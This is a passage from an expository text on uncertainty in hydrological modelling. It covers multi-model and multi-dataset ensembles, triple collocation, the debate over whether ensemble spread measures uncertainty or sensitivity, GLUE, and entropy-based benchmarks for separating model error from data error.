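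The remaining 0.25 is the interaction. The models differ by 2 mm on record 1 and by 4 mm on record 2, so the effect of changing the model depends on the record. In the earlier derivation, this was the term $(g_m-\bar g)e$, the small part of an input error that affects the members' disagreement. It can't be attributed to either source alone, because it would disappear if the two records were the same or if both models responded to rainfall the same way.

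The division is possible only because the modeller ran all four combinations. If she had run only model A on record 1 and model B on record 2, the predictions would have been 10 and 22, with a variance of 36. The opposite pairing would have given 12 and 18, with a variance of 9. She could not have told from either pair how much of the difference came from the rainfall.

In the full table, most of the variance comes from the input, which suggests checking the rainfall before improving the models. But the input variance of 20.25 measures how much the flow predictions change when one rainfall record replaces the other. It reflects rainfall error only to the extent that the two records' errors differ.

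### Studies with several rainfall datasets

Kratzert and colleagues used three gridded datasets, which estimate the weather between measurement sites. Their temperatures are fairly similar, but their rainfall often differs, and no dataset is the most accurate everywhere. The researchers trained LSTMs on each dataset alone, on each pair and on all three together. For each of these seven sets of inputs, they averaged the predictions of ten networks with different random starts. They trained every network on all 531 catchments at once, using records from 1999 to 2008, and tested it on the preceding ten years.

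They scored the predictions by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the catchment's mean flow. A perfect model scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. The median score across catchments was 0.82 with all three datasets and 0.77 with the best single dataset. In 351 of the 531 catchments, the networks with three datasets scored higher than the best of the networks with one.

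A single network using the best rainfall dataset scored 0.74. Averaging ten such networks, each with a different random start, raised the score to 0.77, but a single network using all three datasets reached 0.80. More random starts could not supply information missing from the rainfall data. Kratzert and colleagues say that ensembles of random starts and ensembles of datasets reduce different kinds of uncertainty.

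Using all three datasets generally helped more in catchments where they disagreed more. So disagreement between inputs did indicate which catchments had more input error to remove, but this doesn't show that it identifies the particular days on which the rainfall is wrong.

In *Ensembling Differentiable Process-based and Data-driven Models with Diverse Meteorological Forcing Datasets*, Li, Song and colleagues varied the model as well as the weather data. They combined LSTMs with δHBV, which represents a catchment as connected stores of snow, soil water and groundwater. A neural network sets δHBV's parameters and is trained through the model's equations, which still require water to balance. They trained each model type on each of the same three datasets with three random starts, giving 18 predictions per catchment per day. The table shows median NSE for a later test period in the same 531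 catchments, averaged over the random starts.

| Predictions averaged | Median NSE |
|---|---|
| None (one model, one dataset) | 0.72–0.74 |
| LSTMs for two datasets | 0.78–0.79 |
| δHBV models for two datasets | 0.77–0.79 |
| LSTM and δHBV for the same dataset | 0.79 |
| LSTMs for all three datasets | 0.81 |
| δHBV models for all three datasets | 0.79 |
| LSTM and δHBV for all three datasets | 0.82 |
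| None (one LSTM with all three datasets as inputs) | 0.80 |

These are scores for accuracy, but they also contain information about disagreement. For any set of predictions and any outcome $y$,

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m - \bar f)^2.$$

The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus their variance. Averaging therefore helps exactly as much as the members disagree. Two models with different datasets gain about as much from averaging as two different model types with the same dataset, so the two changes must produce disagreement of roughly similar size. (Medians across catchments don't follow the formula exactly, so this is only approximate.)

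The gain from changing the dataset may not come from the input alone, though. In the two-by-two example, the same two models ran on both records. Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, so changing the dataset also changed the model. An LSTM trained on Maurer may have learned to correct for Maurer's timing, which would bring its predictions closer to those of an LSTM trained on Daymet. Separate training can also push predictions apart, because random starts alone produce some disagreement.

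Li and colleagues also report the spread directly, pooled over datasets and random starts. Its typical value was 0.72 for the LSTMs and 0.61 for δHBV, and it was larger when they combined the two. But they conclude that δHBV is more sensitive to errors in rainfall, and that its simulations generally differed more from one dataset to another. If that's right, random starts must have contributed more to the LSTMs' spread than to δHBV's. The pooled figures don't separate the effect of random starts from that of datasets, but dividing the variance of the 18 predictions, as in the two-by-two example, would.

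δHBV may be more sensitive because it must balance water, so it can't easily compensate for rain that is recorded a day late or in the wrong amount, whereas an LSTM can shift the rain and to some extent rescale it. Where the LSTM did better than δHBV, averaging δHBV over the three datasets also tended to help, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that poor weather data caused much of the gap. So when an LSTM and δHBV disagree, the reason may be an input error that only one of them can compensate for. This would appear in the interaction in a crossed design, but with only one rainfall record it would look like ordinary disagreement between models.

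They also tried a shared error, multiplying all the rainfall by 1.1. Accuracy fell slightly for both model types, and averaging still helped about as much as before. Since the benefit of averaging equals the members' variance, this suggests the disagreement didn't change much, as you would expect if the extra rain shifted all the predictions together.

Averaging separate models, one per dataset, scored slightly higher here than giving one network all three datasets, at 0.81 against 0.80 for single networks. Averaging also keeps a separate prediction for each dataset, so a forecaster can see a conflict between datasets in the spread of the predictions. A network that receives all three combines them into one prediction. Ten such networks might combine conflicting rainfall data in nearly the same way, and their spread would then give no sign of the conflict.

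### Errors that all the datasets share

Disagreement between datasets, like disagreement between models, doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every dataset records the true rainfall plus a shared error $c$ and an error of its own, $c$ cancels when you subtract one dataset from another. Suppose 50 mm falls in a storm that passes between the rain gauges, and three datasets that rely on those gauges estimate 24, 25 and 26 mm. The estimates differ by at most 2 mm, but each is about 25 mm too low.

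Li and colleagues describe Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS as independent sources, but Kratzert and colleagues state that the three datasets' errors are not independent. Datasets from independent organisations can still have related errors. Kratzert and colleagues nevertheless estimated each dataset's error with a method that assumes independent errors, because nobody knows the true rainfall over a whole catchment.

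The method is triple collocation. It treats each dataset as the true value multiplied by some constant, plus separate random noise. If $C_{ij}$ is the covariance between datasets $i$ and $j$, the error variance of dataset 1 is

$$\sigma_1^2 = C_{11} - \frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{C_{23}}.$$

The fraction estimates how much of dataset 1's variance comes from real changes in rainfall, since only real changes should make separate datasets rise and fall together. What's left is noise. (Rainfall errors tend to grow with the amount of rain, so Kratzert and colleagues applied the formula to the logarithm of rainfall.)

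Now suppose the true rainfall has a variance of 100. Dataset 1 has its own error with a variance of 25. Datasets 2 and 3 share an error with a variance of 25, and each adds its own noise with a variance of 5. Dataset 1 is the most accurate, with an error variance of 25 against 30 for the others. The covariances are $C_{12}=C_{13}=100$ and $C_{23}=125$, and the variance of dataset 1 is 125. The formula gives dataset 1 an error variance of 125 − 100 × 100/125 = 45, but gives datasets 2 and 3 only 5 each. Because datasets 2 and 3 share an error, the most accurate dataset appears to be much the least accurate.

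Kratzert and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Rocky Mountains. They expected LSTMs to perform worse where triple collocation indicated large rainfall errors. This was true for Daymet, but Maurer showed no clear pattern, and with NLDAS the LSTMs performed better where the indicated errors were larger. The NLDAS result was partly due to a cluster of mountain catchments where NLDAS disagreed with the other two datasets yet produced good flow predictions. They conclude that NLDAS was generally the better dataset there, and that triple collocation had measured disagreement rather than error. An error shared by Daymet and Maurer in those catchments would explain the result, but they don't establish that there was one.

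Someone comparing only the rainfall datasets would have concluded that NLDAS was the faulty one. The river's flow, a separate measurement of the water that fell, contradicted that conclusion. Hydrologists can also use flow to estimate rainfall errors inside a model, as Thyer and colleagues did with their storm multipliers.

If all three datasets share the error with a variance of 25, none of them looks suspicious. Every covariance rises to 125, so the formula counts the shared error as real rainfall and measures only the separate noise. A fourth dataset based on the same gauges would not reveal the error, but a new gauge in the path of the storm might.

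## Why have hydrologists called ensembles sensitivity analyses?

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a prediction changes when the modeller changes something that went into it. The table of two models and two rainfall records was a sensitivity analysis. Its figures would stay the same even if a new gauge showed that both records were far too low.

Nearing and Gupta argue that the spread of a multi-model ensemble measures sensitivity, and that it cannot "even partially" quantify uncertainty. The relationship between sensitivity and uncertainty is still unsettled. A position paper, *The future of sensitivity analysis*, lists clarifying it as one of six areas that need more attention.

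### The spread depends on the list of models

To combine $M$ models, a modeller gives each one a weight $w_m$, with the weights adding up to 1. If model $m$ assigns the probability $p_m(y \mid x)$ to a flow $y$ given the inputs $x$, the ensemble's prediction is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, p_m(y \mid x).$$

The modeller supplied everything on the right-hand side. Until someone compares the prediction with records, it contains only what the modeller put in.

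Suppose three equally weighted models predict flows of 10, 12 and 20 mm. Their standard deviation is 4.3 mm (dividing by $M$). Two other research groups then contribute copies of the model predicting 12 mm. The standard deviation falls to 3.5 mm, so the predictions seem more certain, although the copies add no information about the river. If the groups had copied the model predicting 20 mm instead, the standard deviation would have risen to 4.5 mm.

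Exact copies are easy to handle because the three can share one model's weight, which restores the 4.3 mm. But real models are more often partial copies, which might have the same snow equations but different soil equations, and it's much less obvious how much weight two such models should share.

Missing models are a bigger problem. Suppose somebody writes a fourth model that includes snowmelt, and it predicts 35 mm. Adding it to the original three raises the standard deviation from 4.3 mm to 9.8 mm. The original figure didn't reflect uncertainty about snowmelt because none of the three models included it. Schwalm et al. (2015) make the same point about models of the land and atmosphere. For example, an ensemble that leaves out the feedback between soil moisture and rainfall doesn't directly inform uncertainty about that feedback.

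Nearing and Gupta accept that a set of plausible models gives a set of plausible outcomes, but they object to treating the range of those outcomes as a plausible range for what the river will do. The river's behaviour could easily fall outside that range, because the modeller can't list alternatives nobody has thought of.

### Updating the weights can hide a shared error

The weights can be learned from data with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the recorded flow, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If one of the models is true, its weight approaches 1 as records accumulate. Nearing and Gupta's objection concerns misspecification, where no single model or mixture of the models describes the real system.

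Suppose two models predict too little flow for every storm, one by 3 mm and the other by 4 mm. The modeller starts with equal weights and assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 mm. Each storm then adds, on average,

$$\frac{4^2 - 3^2}{2 \times 5^2} = 0.14$$

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the better model. After 50 storms the odds are typically about 1,100 to 1. The standard deviation between the models has fallen from 0.5 mm to about 0.03 mm, because almost all the weight is now on one of them. That model still predicts 3 mm too little every time. The records have told the modeller which model is better, and the spread now suggests that no model error is left.

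Updating can also fail to find the best model. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, studied rules that sort cases into two categories. Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so they turned each sorting rule into a probability model in a standard way, by assuming it makes mistakes equally often on every kind of case. They proved that when this assumption is false, updating over an infinite list of rules can remain worse than the best rule on the list, no matter how much data arrives. If the best rule is wrong 20 percent of the time, the Bayesian prediction can stay wrong almost 26 percent of the time, and predictions from the single most probable rule can be wrong up to 36 percent of the time. Another method, given the same data and initial weights, does approach the best rule.

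Nearing and Gupta cite this work for the claim that such predictions are sometimes worse than chance. The theorem behind these figures doesn't go that far, since the error rates it establishes all stay below 50 percent. (A second theorem caps the Bayesian error in this example at 72 percent, so it doesn't rule out predictions worse than chance either.)

The permanent failure also requires an infinite list of rules. For a finite list of $n$ rules, Grünwald and Langford show a disadvantage only while there are fewer than $\log_2 n$ records, which is about 10 records for 1,000 rules. Hydrologists usually have a few models and thousands of daily flow records, so the first problem, in which updating settles on the best of several wrong models, seems more relevant to them.

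### Testing a model requires knowing the data error

To update the weights, the modeller also has to say how large the errors in the rainfall and flow records are likely to be. In *Information vs. Uncertainty as the Foundation for a Science of Environmental Modeling*, Nearing and Gupta (2017) tested how much this choice matters. They ran a model called HyMod on weather records from the Leaf River catchment in Mississippi and treated the simulated flow as the truth. They then calculated whether this flow favoured a Nash cascade (a chain of three water stores) or the similarly simple "abc" model.

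They ran each model with 500 parameter sets on 500 versions of the rainfall, for 250,000 runs per model. They repeated the calculation for nine combinations of assumed data errors, pairing three sizes of rainfall error with three sizes of flow error. Which model was more probable depended on the combination, as some gave the Nash cascade more than half the probability and others favoured the abc model.

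A smaller example shows how this can happen. Models A and B each have two equally plausible parameter settings. A's settings miss the recorded flow by 1 and 9 mm, and B's both miss it by 4 mm. If the modeller assumes that the flow record has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 mm, only A's first setting is credible, and A gets 99.9 percent of the probability. If the assumed standard deviation is 5 mm, both of B's settings are fairly credible while A's second setting is still poor, so B gets 55 percent.

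The modeller would therefore like to measure the data error first. But measuring the error in a rainfall record requires knowing how much rain really fell over the catchment, and a hydrologist who infers this from the flow needs a model she already trusts. Thyer and colleagues' storm multipliers, for example, compensated for faults in the model as well as in the rainfall. Nearing and Gupta conclude that the reasoning is circular, because any comparison with records tests the model of the catchment and the model of the instruments together. Their 2017 paper even calls measurement error a form of model error, on the grounds that the data are what the instrument produced and the mistake lies in how people interpret them.

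They conclude from these steps that no theorem connects the spread of any feasible ensemble to uncertainty. They propose instead to measure how much of the information in its inputs a model fails to use.

### How the claim developed

Nearing, Mocko and colleagues made a milder version of the claim in 2016 in *Benchmarking NLDAS-2 Soil Moisture and Evapotranspiration to Separate Uncertainty Contributions*, which evaluated four land-surface models. They wrote that multi-model ensembles show how sensitive predictions are to the choice of model structure but can't be used to attribute uncertainty to its sources. They reasoned that any set of weights over models leaves out the truth, so sampling more models doesn't bring the estimate closer to a true value. They still used "uncertainty" for the quantity they measured themselves, which was entropy.

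The same year, Nearing, Tian and colleagues (2016) argued in *A philosophical basis for hydrological uncertainty* that the concept of uncertainty makes sense only within a theory of knowledge. By 2017, Nearing and Gupta wanted to abandon the concept. They wrote that all probability distributions are wrong and that entropy has no systematic relationship with uncertainty, and they withdrew their own earlier wording. In a conference abstract, *Uncertainty vs. Information*, Nearing (2017) also proposed that modellers stop evaluating models by quantifying or reducing uncertainty.

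The critique also applies to a single model that outputs its own error bars, because those rely on an assumed probability distribution. If the lack of a guarantee disqualifies an ensemble's spread, it disqualifies those error bars too, so the argument doesn't help a forecaster choose between them. Nearing and Gupta say that no reliable way to estimate uncertainty in forecasts exists yet. The 2018 paper's statement about ensembles sounds like a comparison with some better way because the paper uses more conventional language, partly to connect this broader position to current practice.

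### "No guarantee" and "no relation"

The argument supports only the weak claim that a modeller can't infer the size of an error from spread alone, because nothing guarantees that the ensemble includes the relevant alternatives. Spread and error may still be related. Models may disagree most about the kinds of storm that hydrologists understand least, and errors may be largest for the same storms. Spread would then be a useful warning, even without a theorem linking it to error. Nearing and Gupta allow for this when they write that nobody can reliably guess whether an ensemble is biased *without empirical testing*.

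The strong claim, that ensembles can't quantify uncertainty even partially, also conflicts with simple algebra. The formula that explained why averaging helps holds for any target, so we can replace the recorded flow with the best possible prediction from the members' shared inputs. The members' average squared model error then equals their variance plus the squared model error of their average. Since a square can't be negative, the average squared model error is at least as large as the variance, however the modeller chose the members. If three models predict 10, 12 and 20 mm from the same inputs, their average squared model error is at least 18.7, whatever the best prediction is. At least one of them must be wrong by 5 mm or more, because no value is less than 5 mm from both 10 and 20.

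The variance among the members sets a minimum on their model error but no maximum, so agreement among them doesn't show that the error is small. The minimum also doesn't apply to the members' average, which is what most forecasters use. The three models average 14 mm, so their average has no model error if the best prediction is 14 mm, but is 16 mm too low if the best prediction is 30 mm. The spread is the same in both cases.

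Nearing and Gupta could reasonably answer that a lower bound on the members' errors isn't what people mean by forecast uncertainty. Their conclusion holds for the error of the ensemble average, which is usually the error that matters, but it's too strong as a claim about every measure and every kind of error.

### Checking the spread against past errors

Weather forecasters have a more practical reply. They can compare an ensemble's spread with its errors on thousands of past forecasts. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the true outcome behaves statistically like one more member, so that swapping it with a member would change none of the statistics. Forecasters call this exchangeability. If it holds, then on average

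$$\text{squared error of the ensemble mean} = \frac{M+1}{M} \times \text{variance},$$

where the variance uses the formula that divides by $M-1$. The truth varies around the members' common centre as much as a member does, and the average of $M$ members adds a little sampling error of its own. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, credit Fortin and colleagues (2014) with one of the proofs.

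If five members have an average variance of 5, the squared error of their mean should average 6. Suppose it averages 9. The ensemble may be under-dispersed, meaning that its spread is too small for its errors, but the excess could also come from errors in the flow record used to measure them. If the record has an independent error with a variance of 3, the remaining 6 matches the expected value. The forecaster has to know the data error before she can tell whether the ensemble is under-dispersed, so the circularity that Nearing and Gupta describe affects this test as well. A constant bias in the predictions can also look like under-dispersion, though it is easier to find and remove.

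Passing the test doesn't prove that the spread is right for each forecast. Dirkson and Buehner show that errors can cancel when the members vary too much from case to case. Imagine a large ensemble that exaggerates each storm's departure from the average flow by 20 percent. The predictable part of these departures has a variance of 100, the river adds unpredictable variation with a variance of 5, and the members have a variance of 9. The average squared error is

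$$0.2^2 \times 100 + 5 = 9,$$

which matches the spread perfectly. Yet for a storm whose flow should be 20 mm above average, the ensemble predicts 24 mm above average. Its expected squared error is 4² + 5 = 21, more than twice the variance. For a storm close to the average, the expected squared error is only 5. The spread is too large for ordinary storms and much too small for unusual ones. Dirkson and Buehner warn that adjusting an ensemble to improve its overall match can make the forecasts worse.

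If past errors are consistently larger than the spread, a forecaster can correct for it. For example, if the average squared error is four times what the variance implies, doubling every standard deviation fixes the average. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) examined temperature forecasts for the western United States and flow forecasts for the Brahmaputra River. It found that more elaborate statistical correction could make the relation between spread and skill as reliable as in a perfect ensemble, but would lose information that the changes in spread might have contained. In the extreme case, a forecaster could assign every day the same, historically correct spread, which would be right on average but would no longer show which days are harder to forecast.

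Even a perfect ensemble can't predict the size of a single error. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 mm, about a third are larger than 3 mm and about a quarter are smaller than 1 mm. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) therefore recommends giving a range of likely errors for each value of the spread. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, point out that the correlation between spread and skill need not be high even when an ensemble samples every source of error correctly. They expect spread to be most useful when it is unusually large or small.

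These checks weaken the claim that spread is uninformative, since anyone with enough past forecasts can measure how well spread has predicted error. But the checks assume that future errors will resemble past ones. Nearing and Gupta find it strange to build a model that everyone knows is wrong and then assume that its errors will keep the same distribution. That assumption may be reasonable for tomorrow's weather, but it's much riskier for a flood larger than any on record or for a catchment after a forest fire.

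### Keeping every acceptable model

Like Nearing and Gupta's critique, Beven's approach starts from the premise that no model is true. In his experience, many different models and parameter sets fit a river's records about equally well, which he calls equifinality. If so, there is little reason to choose the one that fits best. In *Causal models as multiple working hypotheses about environmental processes*, Beven (2012) instead treats the models as competing hypotheses.

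In 1992, Beven and Andrew Binley introduced a method for working this way called generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation, or GLUE. The hydrologist draws many parameter sets at random, often for several model structures, and runs the model with each. She scores every run against the records, rejects those that fit too poorly and weights the rest by their scores. The score doesn't have to be a formal probability. In later versions, she sets limits of acceptability before running the models, based on how accurate she thinks the data are.

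For example, the record may show a flow of 20 mm, and a hydrologist may judge from the rating curve that the true flow was between 17 and 23 mm. Of 1,000 parameter sets, perhaps 40 predict flows within those limits. For a larger storm, those 40 predict anything from 45 to 75 mm. Their disagreement shows what the record does not determine, much as it does in version space learning, except that here a model only has to fit the records approximately.

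All 1,000 models may also fail the limits of acceptability, whereas Bayes' rule by itself never rejects the whole list, because the updated weights always add up to 1. If they all fail, the hydrologist knows that something is wrong with the models or with her limits. If the gauge caught only half the rain, good models will predict about half the flow and fail the test. Wider limits would let them pass, but would also let poor models pass.

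GLUE therefore doesn't remove the circularity, because someone still has to judge the data before testing the models. Beven suggests recording such judgements in a "condition tree", which sets out the assumptions behind an uncertainty estimate so that other people can challenge them. GLUE also doesn't supply the missing models. The range from 45 to 75 mm depends on which structures and parameter values the hydrologist sampled, so Nearing and Gupta's critique applies to it too. But GLUE does give the spread a clearer meaning, as the disagreement that remains among the models she tried, given the limits she set.

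### Which objections apply to neural networks?

The duplicate problem mostly disappears when an ensemble's members differ only in their random starts, because the modeller runs one training procedure several times instead of choosing each member individually. If many of the networks predict 12 mm, that's because the procedure often leads to 12 mm. As she trains more networks, the variance of their predictions approaches a fixed value, which is the procedure's variance across all possible random starts.

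This is the kind of convergence theorem that hand-picked ensembles lack, although five networks give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the predictions are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 70 percent of the true variance with five networks, 47 percent with ten and 14 percent with 100. The true variance is the part of a single network's expected squared error that averaging a very large number of networks would remove.

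A random-start ensemble covers a narrower range of hypotheses than most hydrological ensembles, because only the random start varies. A hydrologist who combines a bucket model with a layered-soil model varies one important assumption on purpose. The spread of a random-start ensemble measures sensitivity to the random start and does not show whether a different design would have predicted something else. Modellers who combine whatever trained networks are available vary more assumptions, but they face the duplicate problem again.

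The objection that no member is true applies less strongly to neural networks, because a large enough network can approximate almost any relation between its inputs and the flow, while a bucket model can't depart from its equations. The blog post *It's MDL Jim, but not as we know it* covers a similar case, where the truth isn't among the models but some of them come arbitrarily close to it. Bayesian updating then finds the truth eventually, though it may need more data than other methods. A deep ensemble doesn't update weights over its members and usually averages them equally, so Grünwald and Langford's result doesn't directly apply to it. The result is more relevant to Bayesian neural networks, although the flexibility of either kind of network can't make up for an input that nobody measured.

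The circularity between model error and data error applies fully to neural networks. A network that predicts a mean and a variance learns both from the same records, using a loss that assumes normally distributed errors. Its predicted variance can therefore include its own mistakes as if they were noise in the data, as happened with the network that never learned the effect of wet ground. Training more networks with the same weakness would not reveal those mistakes.

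## Can model error and data error be separated without relying on disagreement?

Instead of using an ensemble, Nearing and Gupta compare a model with the best prediction its inputs allow. If a flexible statistical model predicts the flow much better from the same rainfall record, the record can't be what limits the first model. Another approach is to describe mathematically how the record might be wrong and estimate the size of its errors together with the model's parameters.

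### A limit on what any model can predict

Gong, Gupta and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating epistemic and aleatory uncertainties during hydrologic modeling*, set out the first approach using entropy. The entropy $H(Y)$ of the recorded flow measures the uncertainty of someone who knows only how often each flow occurs. Learning the inputs $X$ reduces it by the mutual information

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

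where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy that remains once the inputs are known. A model turns the inputs into a prediction $\hat Y$, and a theorem called the data processing inequality states that

$$I(\hat Y;Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

Anyone who has the inputs can run the model, so whatever she could learn about the flow from the prediction, she could also learn from the inputs. A model can waste information but can't create any. The entropy of the flow therefore has three parts:

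$$H(Y) = \underbrace{H(Y) - I(X;Y)}_{\text{missing from the inputs}} + \underbrace{I(X;Y) - I(\hat Y;Y)}_{\text{lost by the model}} + \underbrace{I(\hat Y;Y)}_{\text{captured}}.$$

Suppose it rains on half of all days, the ground is wet on half of all days regardless of rain, and the river floods exactly when rain falls on wet ground. It then floods on a quarter of days, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bit. If the inputs include both rain and wetness, they fully determine the outcome. A model that ignores wetness can only predict a 50 percent chance of a flood on rainy days and no chance on days without rain. That leaves 0.5 bit of uncertainty on average, so the model captures 0.31 of the 0.81 bit that the inputs provide.

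Five such models would agree perfectly, so the entropy split for ensembles would count the whole 0.5 bit as the data part.

$I(X;Y)$ is unknown for real rivers, so Nearing and Gupta train a benchmark, a flexible data-driven model such as a neural network, on the same inputs. The inequality also applies to the benchmark, so the benchmark can't capture more information than is available. If it captures more than the model does, the difference is therefore a lower bound on the information the model loses.

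If the benchmark captures 80 percent of the flow's entropy and the model captures 65 percent, the inputs contain at least 80 percent. The model therefore misses at least 15 points that are available in the inputs, and at most 20 points are missing from the data. A better benchmark might capture 90 percent, which would raise the first bound to 25 points and lower the second to 10.

Nearing and Gupta want the method to underestimate the model's loss, because they use it to test hypotheses. If the benchmark outperforms the model, the model is failing to use some information in its inputs, and a modeller can improve it without collecting new data. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, since the model may be excellent or the benchmark may be poor. The test doesn't assign probabilities to competing models, so it avoids the problems that arise when all of them are wrong. *The quantity and quality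 of information in hydrologic models* (Nearing and Gupta, 2015) had already developed the general theory of how much information a model supplies.

A model can be inaccurate without losing information, though. One that always predicts exactly half the flow loses none, because doubling its predictions gives the true flow. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is insensitive to this sort of bias and recommend using it alongside other measures.

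### When the bound can fail

The benchmark must be scored on records it wasn't trained on. Suppose a benchmark stores 1,000 past storms and their flows. If no two storms have identical inputs, it can look up every flow exactly, including the errors in the flow record. It would appear to capture 100 percent of the entropy, as if the data were missing no information, yet it might be useless for predicting the next storm. The inequality doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that a model has access to the inputs but not to the outcomes it is predicting.

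The benchmark and the model also need identical inputs. Gong and colleagues compared three models in two catchments in the southern United States and one in southern China. They estimated that the inputs left 44 to 53 percent of the flow's entropy unexplained. The models lost between about an eighth of the available information (the Xinanjiang model in the Chinese catchment) and just over half (HyMod in the Leaf River catchment).

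But the estimate of the available information also used recorded flows from the preceding days, as a stand-in for the water already stored in the catchment. The models received only rainfall and potential evapotranspiration, which is the amount of water the air could take up if the ground were wet enough. Rivers usually rise and fall gradually, so yesterday's flow is a good predictor of today's. Some of the information that the models appeared to lose may therefore have come from flow records they were not given.

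The method of estimating information can also introduce errors. Gong and colleagues tested theirs on flows that HyMod had generated, after adding random errors to the inputs and flows. HyMod therefore described the catchment perfectly and lost no information. Yet the method estimated less information in the inputs than in HyMod's predictions, which the inequality rules out. It had underestimated the available information, even with past flows included. In real catchments, this would make the models' losses look too small, while the extra inputs would make them look too large. The published figures don't show which effect is bigger.

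The percentage missing from the data also depends on how precisely the modeller wants to know the flow. Gong and colleagues sort flows into bins to calculate entropy. If the bins are already narrow, halving their width adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nat (the unit for natural logarithms), to the entropy of the flow but barely changes the mutual information. For the Leaf River, this would raise the missing share from 44 to 55 percent, though the data would be no worse. The model's loss in nats would stay about the same, so it is the more meaningful figure.

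### A benchmark for four land-surface models

Nearing and colleagues applied the method to NLDAS-2, a system that runs four land-surface models across North America and is used mainly to assess drought and provide starting conditions for weather forecasts. They compared the models with hourly measurements of soil moisture at 49 sites and evapotranspiration (the water that evaporates from soil and plants) at 50 sites.

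To separate errors in the weather data from errors in the models' parameters, which describe the soil and vegetation at each site, the study used two kinds of benchmark. The first was a separate regression for each site, trained to predict the measurements from roughly the preceding 25 days of weather. The second was a single regression trained on all sites together, using both the weather and the parameters. A regression for one site can learn that site's peculiarities from its own records, but the shared regression has to infer them from the parameters, so it captures less if the parameters describe the sites badly.

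The table shows how much each source contributed to the total uncertainty in the predictions, with ranges covering the four models.

| Prediction | Weather data | Soil and vegetation parameters | Model structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture, top 10 cm | 25–26% | 51–62% | 12–24% |
| Soil moisture, top 100 cm | 17% | 51–70% | 14–32% |
| Evapotranspiration | 68–69% | 20–22% | 10–11% |

For example, if the entropy of the measurements of moisture in the top 10 cm is set at 100, the weather benchmarks captured 77, the shared benchmark captured about 28, and a model called Noah captured about 9. So 23 points were lost in the weather data, about 49 in the parameters and about 19 in Noah itself. Noah used only a third of the information available to it. SAC-SMA, the best of the four models on this measure, used about half, but its parameters contained less information to begin with.

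If the soil and vegetation parameters count as inputs, most of Noah's problem is data error, since no model using the same inputs could recover the information missing from them. This would be hard to learn from the spread of the four models' predictions. The predictions might differ because the models use different equations, or agree because the models rely on similar maps.

However, Nearing and colleagues scored the benchmarks on the same records they had used for training, because they wanted to measure the information in the inputs, not to make forecasts. They argue that inputs are fully informative if they distinguish every case with a different outcome. But each benchmark used about 240 weather values, so hardly any two hours would have had identical inputs. A flexible enough regression could tell the hours apart and reproduce the measurement noise.

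The single-site benchmarks could probably overfit more easily. Each regression could summarize its site's data with 1,000 reference points, while a shared regression had only 2,000 for about 50 sites. Overfitting at single sites would make the weather data look better than they were and the parameters look worse. The large share attributed to parameters may therefore be partly a result of the design. Testing on unseen years would help settle this.

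The share of error attributed to the weather data also includes some errors unrelated to the weather. If a soil probe gives noisy readings, even perfect weather data can't predict the noise, but the method attributes it to information missing from the weather record.

Even a perfect benchmark wouldn't show how uncertain tomorrow's prediction is, because mutual information is an average over a whole data set. A loss of 15 points could mean that a model does slightly worse than it should every day, or that it does well on most days and fails whenever snow melts. Gong and colleagues can turn the remaining entropy into error bars, but only by assuming a shape for the distribution of errors. Nearing and Gupta concede that information theory doesn't yet offer a reliable way to carry uncertainty into new predictions. They suggest building models that treat every outcome as possible at first and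 then use physical laws to rule some out, but they give no working example.

A forecaster could compare the benchmark's prediction for tomorrow with the model's, but she would still be relying on disagreement, because the two form an ensemble. A large difference would be a useful warning about the model if the benchmark has been better in similar conditions.

### Giving the rainfall its own errors

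The second approach treats the true rainfall as unknown. Bayesian Total Error Analysis, the method that produced Thyer and colleagues' storm multipliers, takes this approach. The modeller gives each storm a multiplier, states in advance how far the multipliers are likely to be from 1, and estimates them together with the model's parameters from the recorded flow.

A rainfall multiplier and a model parameter may be hard to separate because the flow can depend mainly on their product. Suppose a gauge records 25 mm, the river delivers 20 mm, and the model assumes that a fixed fraction of the rain reaches the river. The multiplier times the fraction must equal 20/25 = 0.8. The flow is equally consistent with the recorded rainfall being right and 80 percent running off, and with the true rainfall being twice the record and 40 percent running off.

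Bayes' rule will still produce an answer, but the modeller's prior assumptions determine it. Suppose she expects a runoff fraction of 0.4 and a multiplier of 1, but their product must double to fit the data. If she uses normal distributions for their logarithms, Bayes' rule splits the logarithm of this adjustment in proportion to the variances she chose. With standard deviations of 0.4 for the multiplier and 0.2 for the runoff fraction, the most probable multiplier is 1.74 and the most probable fraction is 0.46. If she swaps the standard deviations, they become 1.15 and 0.70. From the same data, she would attribute most of the discrepancy to the gauge in the first case and to the model in the second.

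More storms help if the runoff fraction is constant, because then only the multipliers can explain why storms differ. But a fault in the model can also vary from storm to storm. Imagine the gauge is perfect, and 60 percent of rain runs off wet ground but only 20 percent runs off dry ground. A model that always uses 40 percent will need multipliers of 1.5 for storms on wet ground and 0.5 on dry ground. The modeller might conclude that the gauge is unreliable when the fault is that the model leaves out wetness.

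This can produce implausible multipliers like those Beven criticizes. The largest of those would mean that the rainfall record contained less than a third of the rain. A 2010 paper by Renard, Kavetski and colleagues on predictive uncertainty in hydrology is subtitled *The challenge of identifying input and structural errors*.

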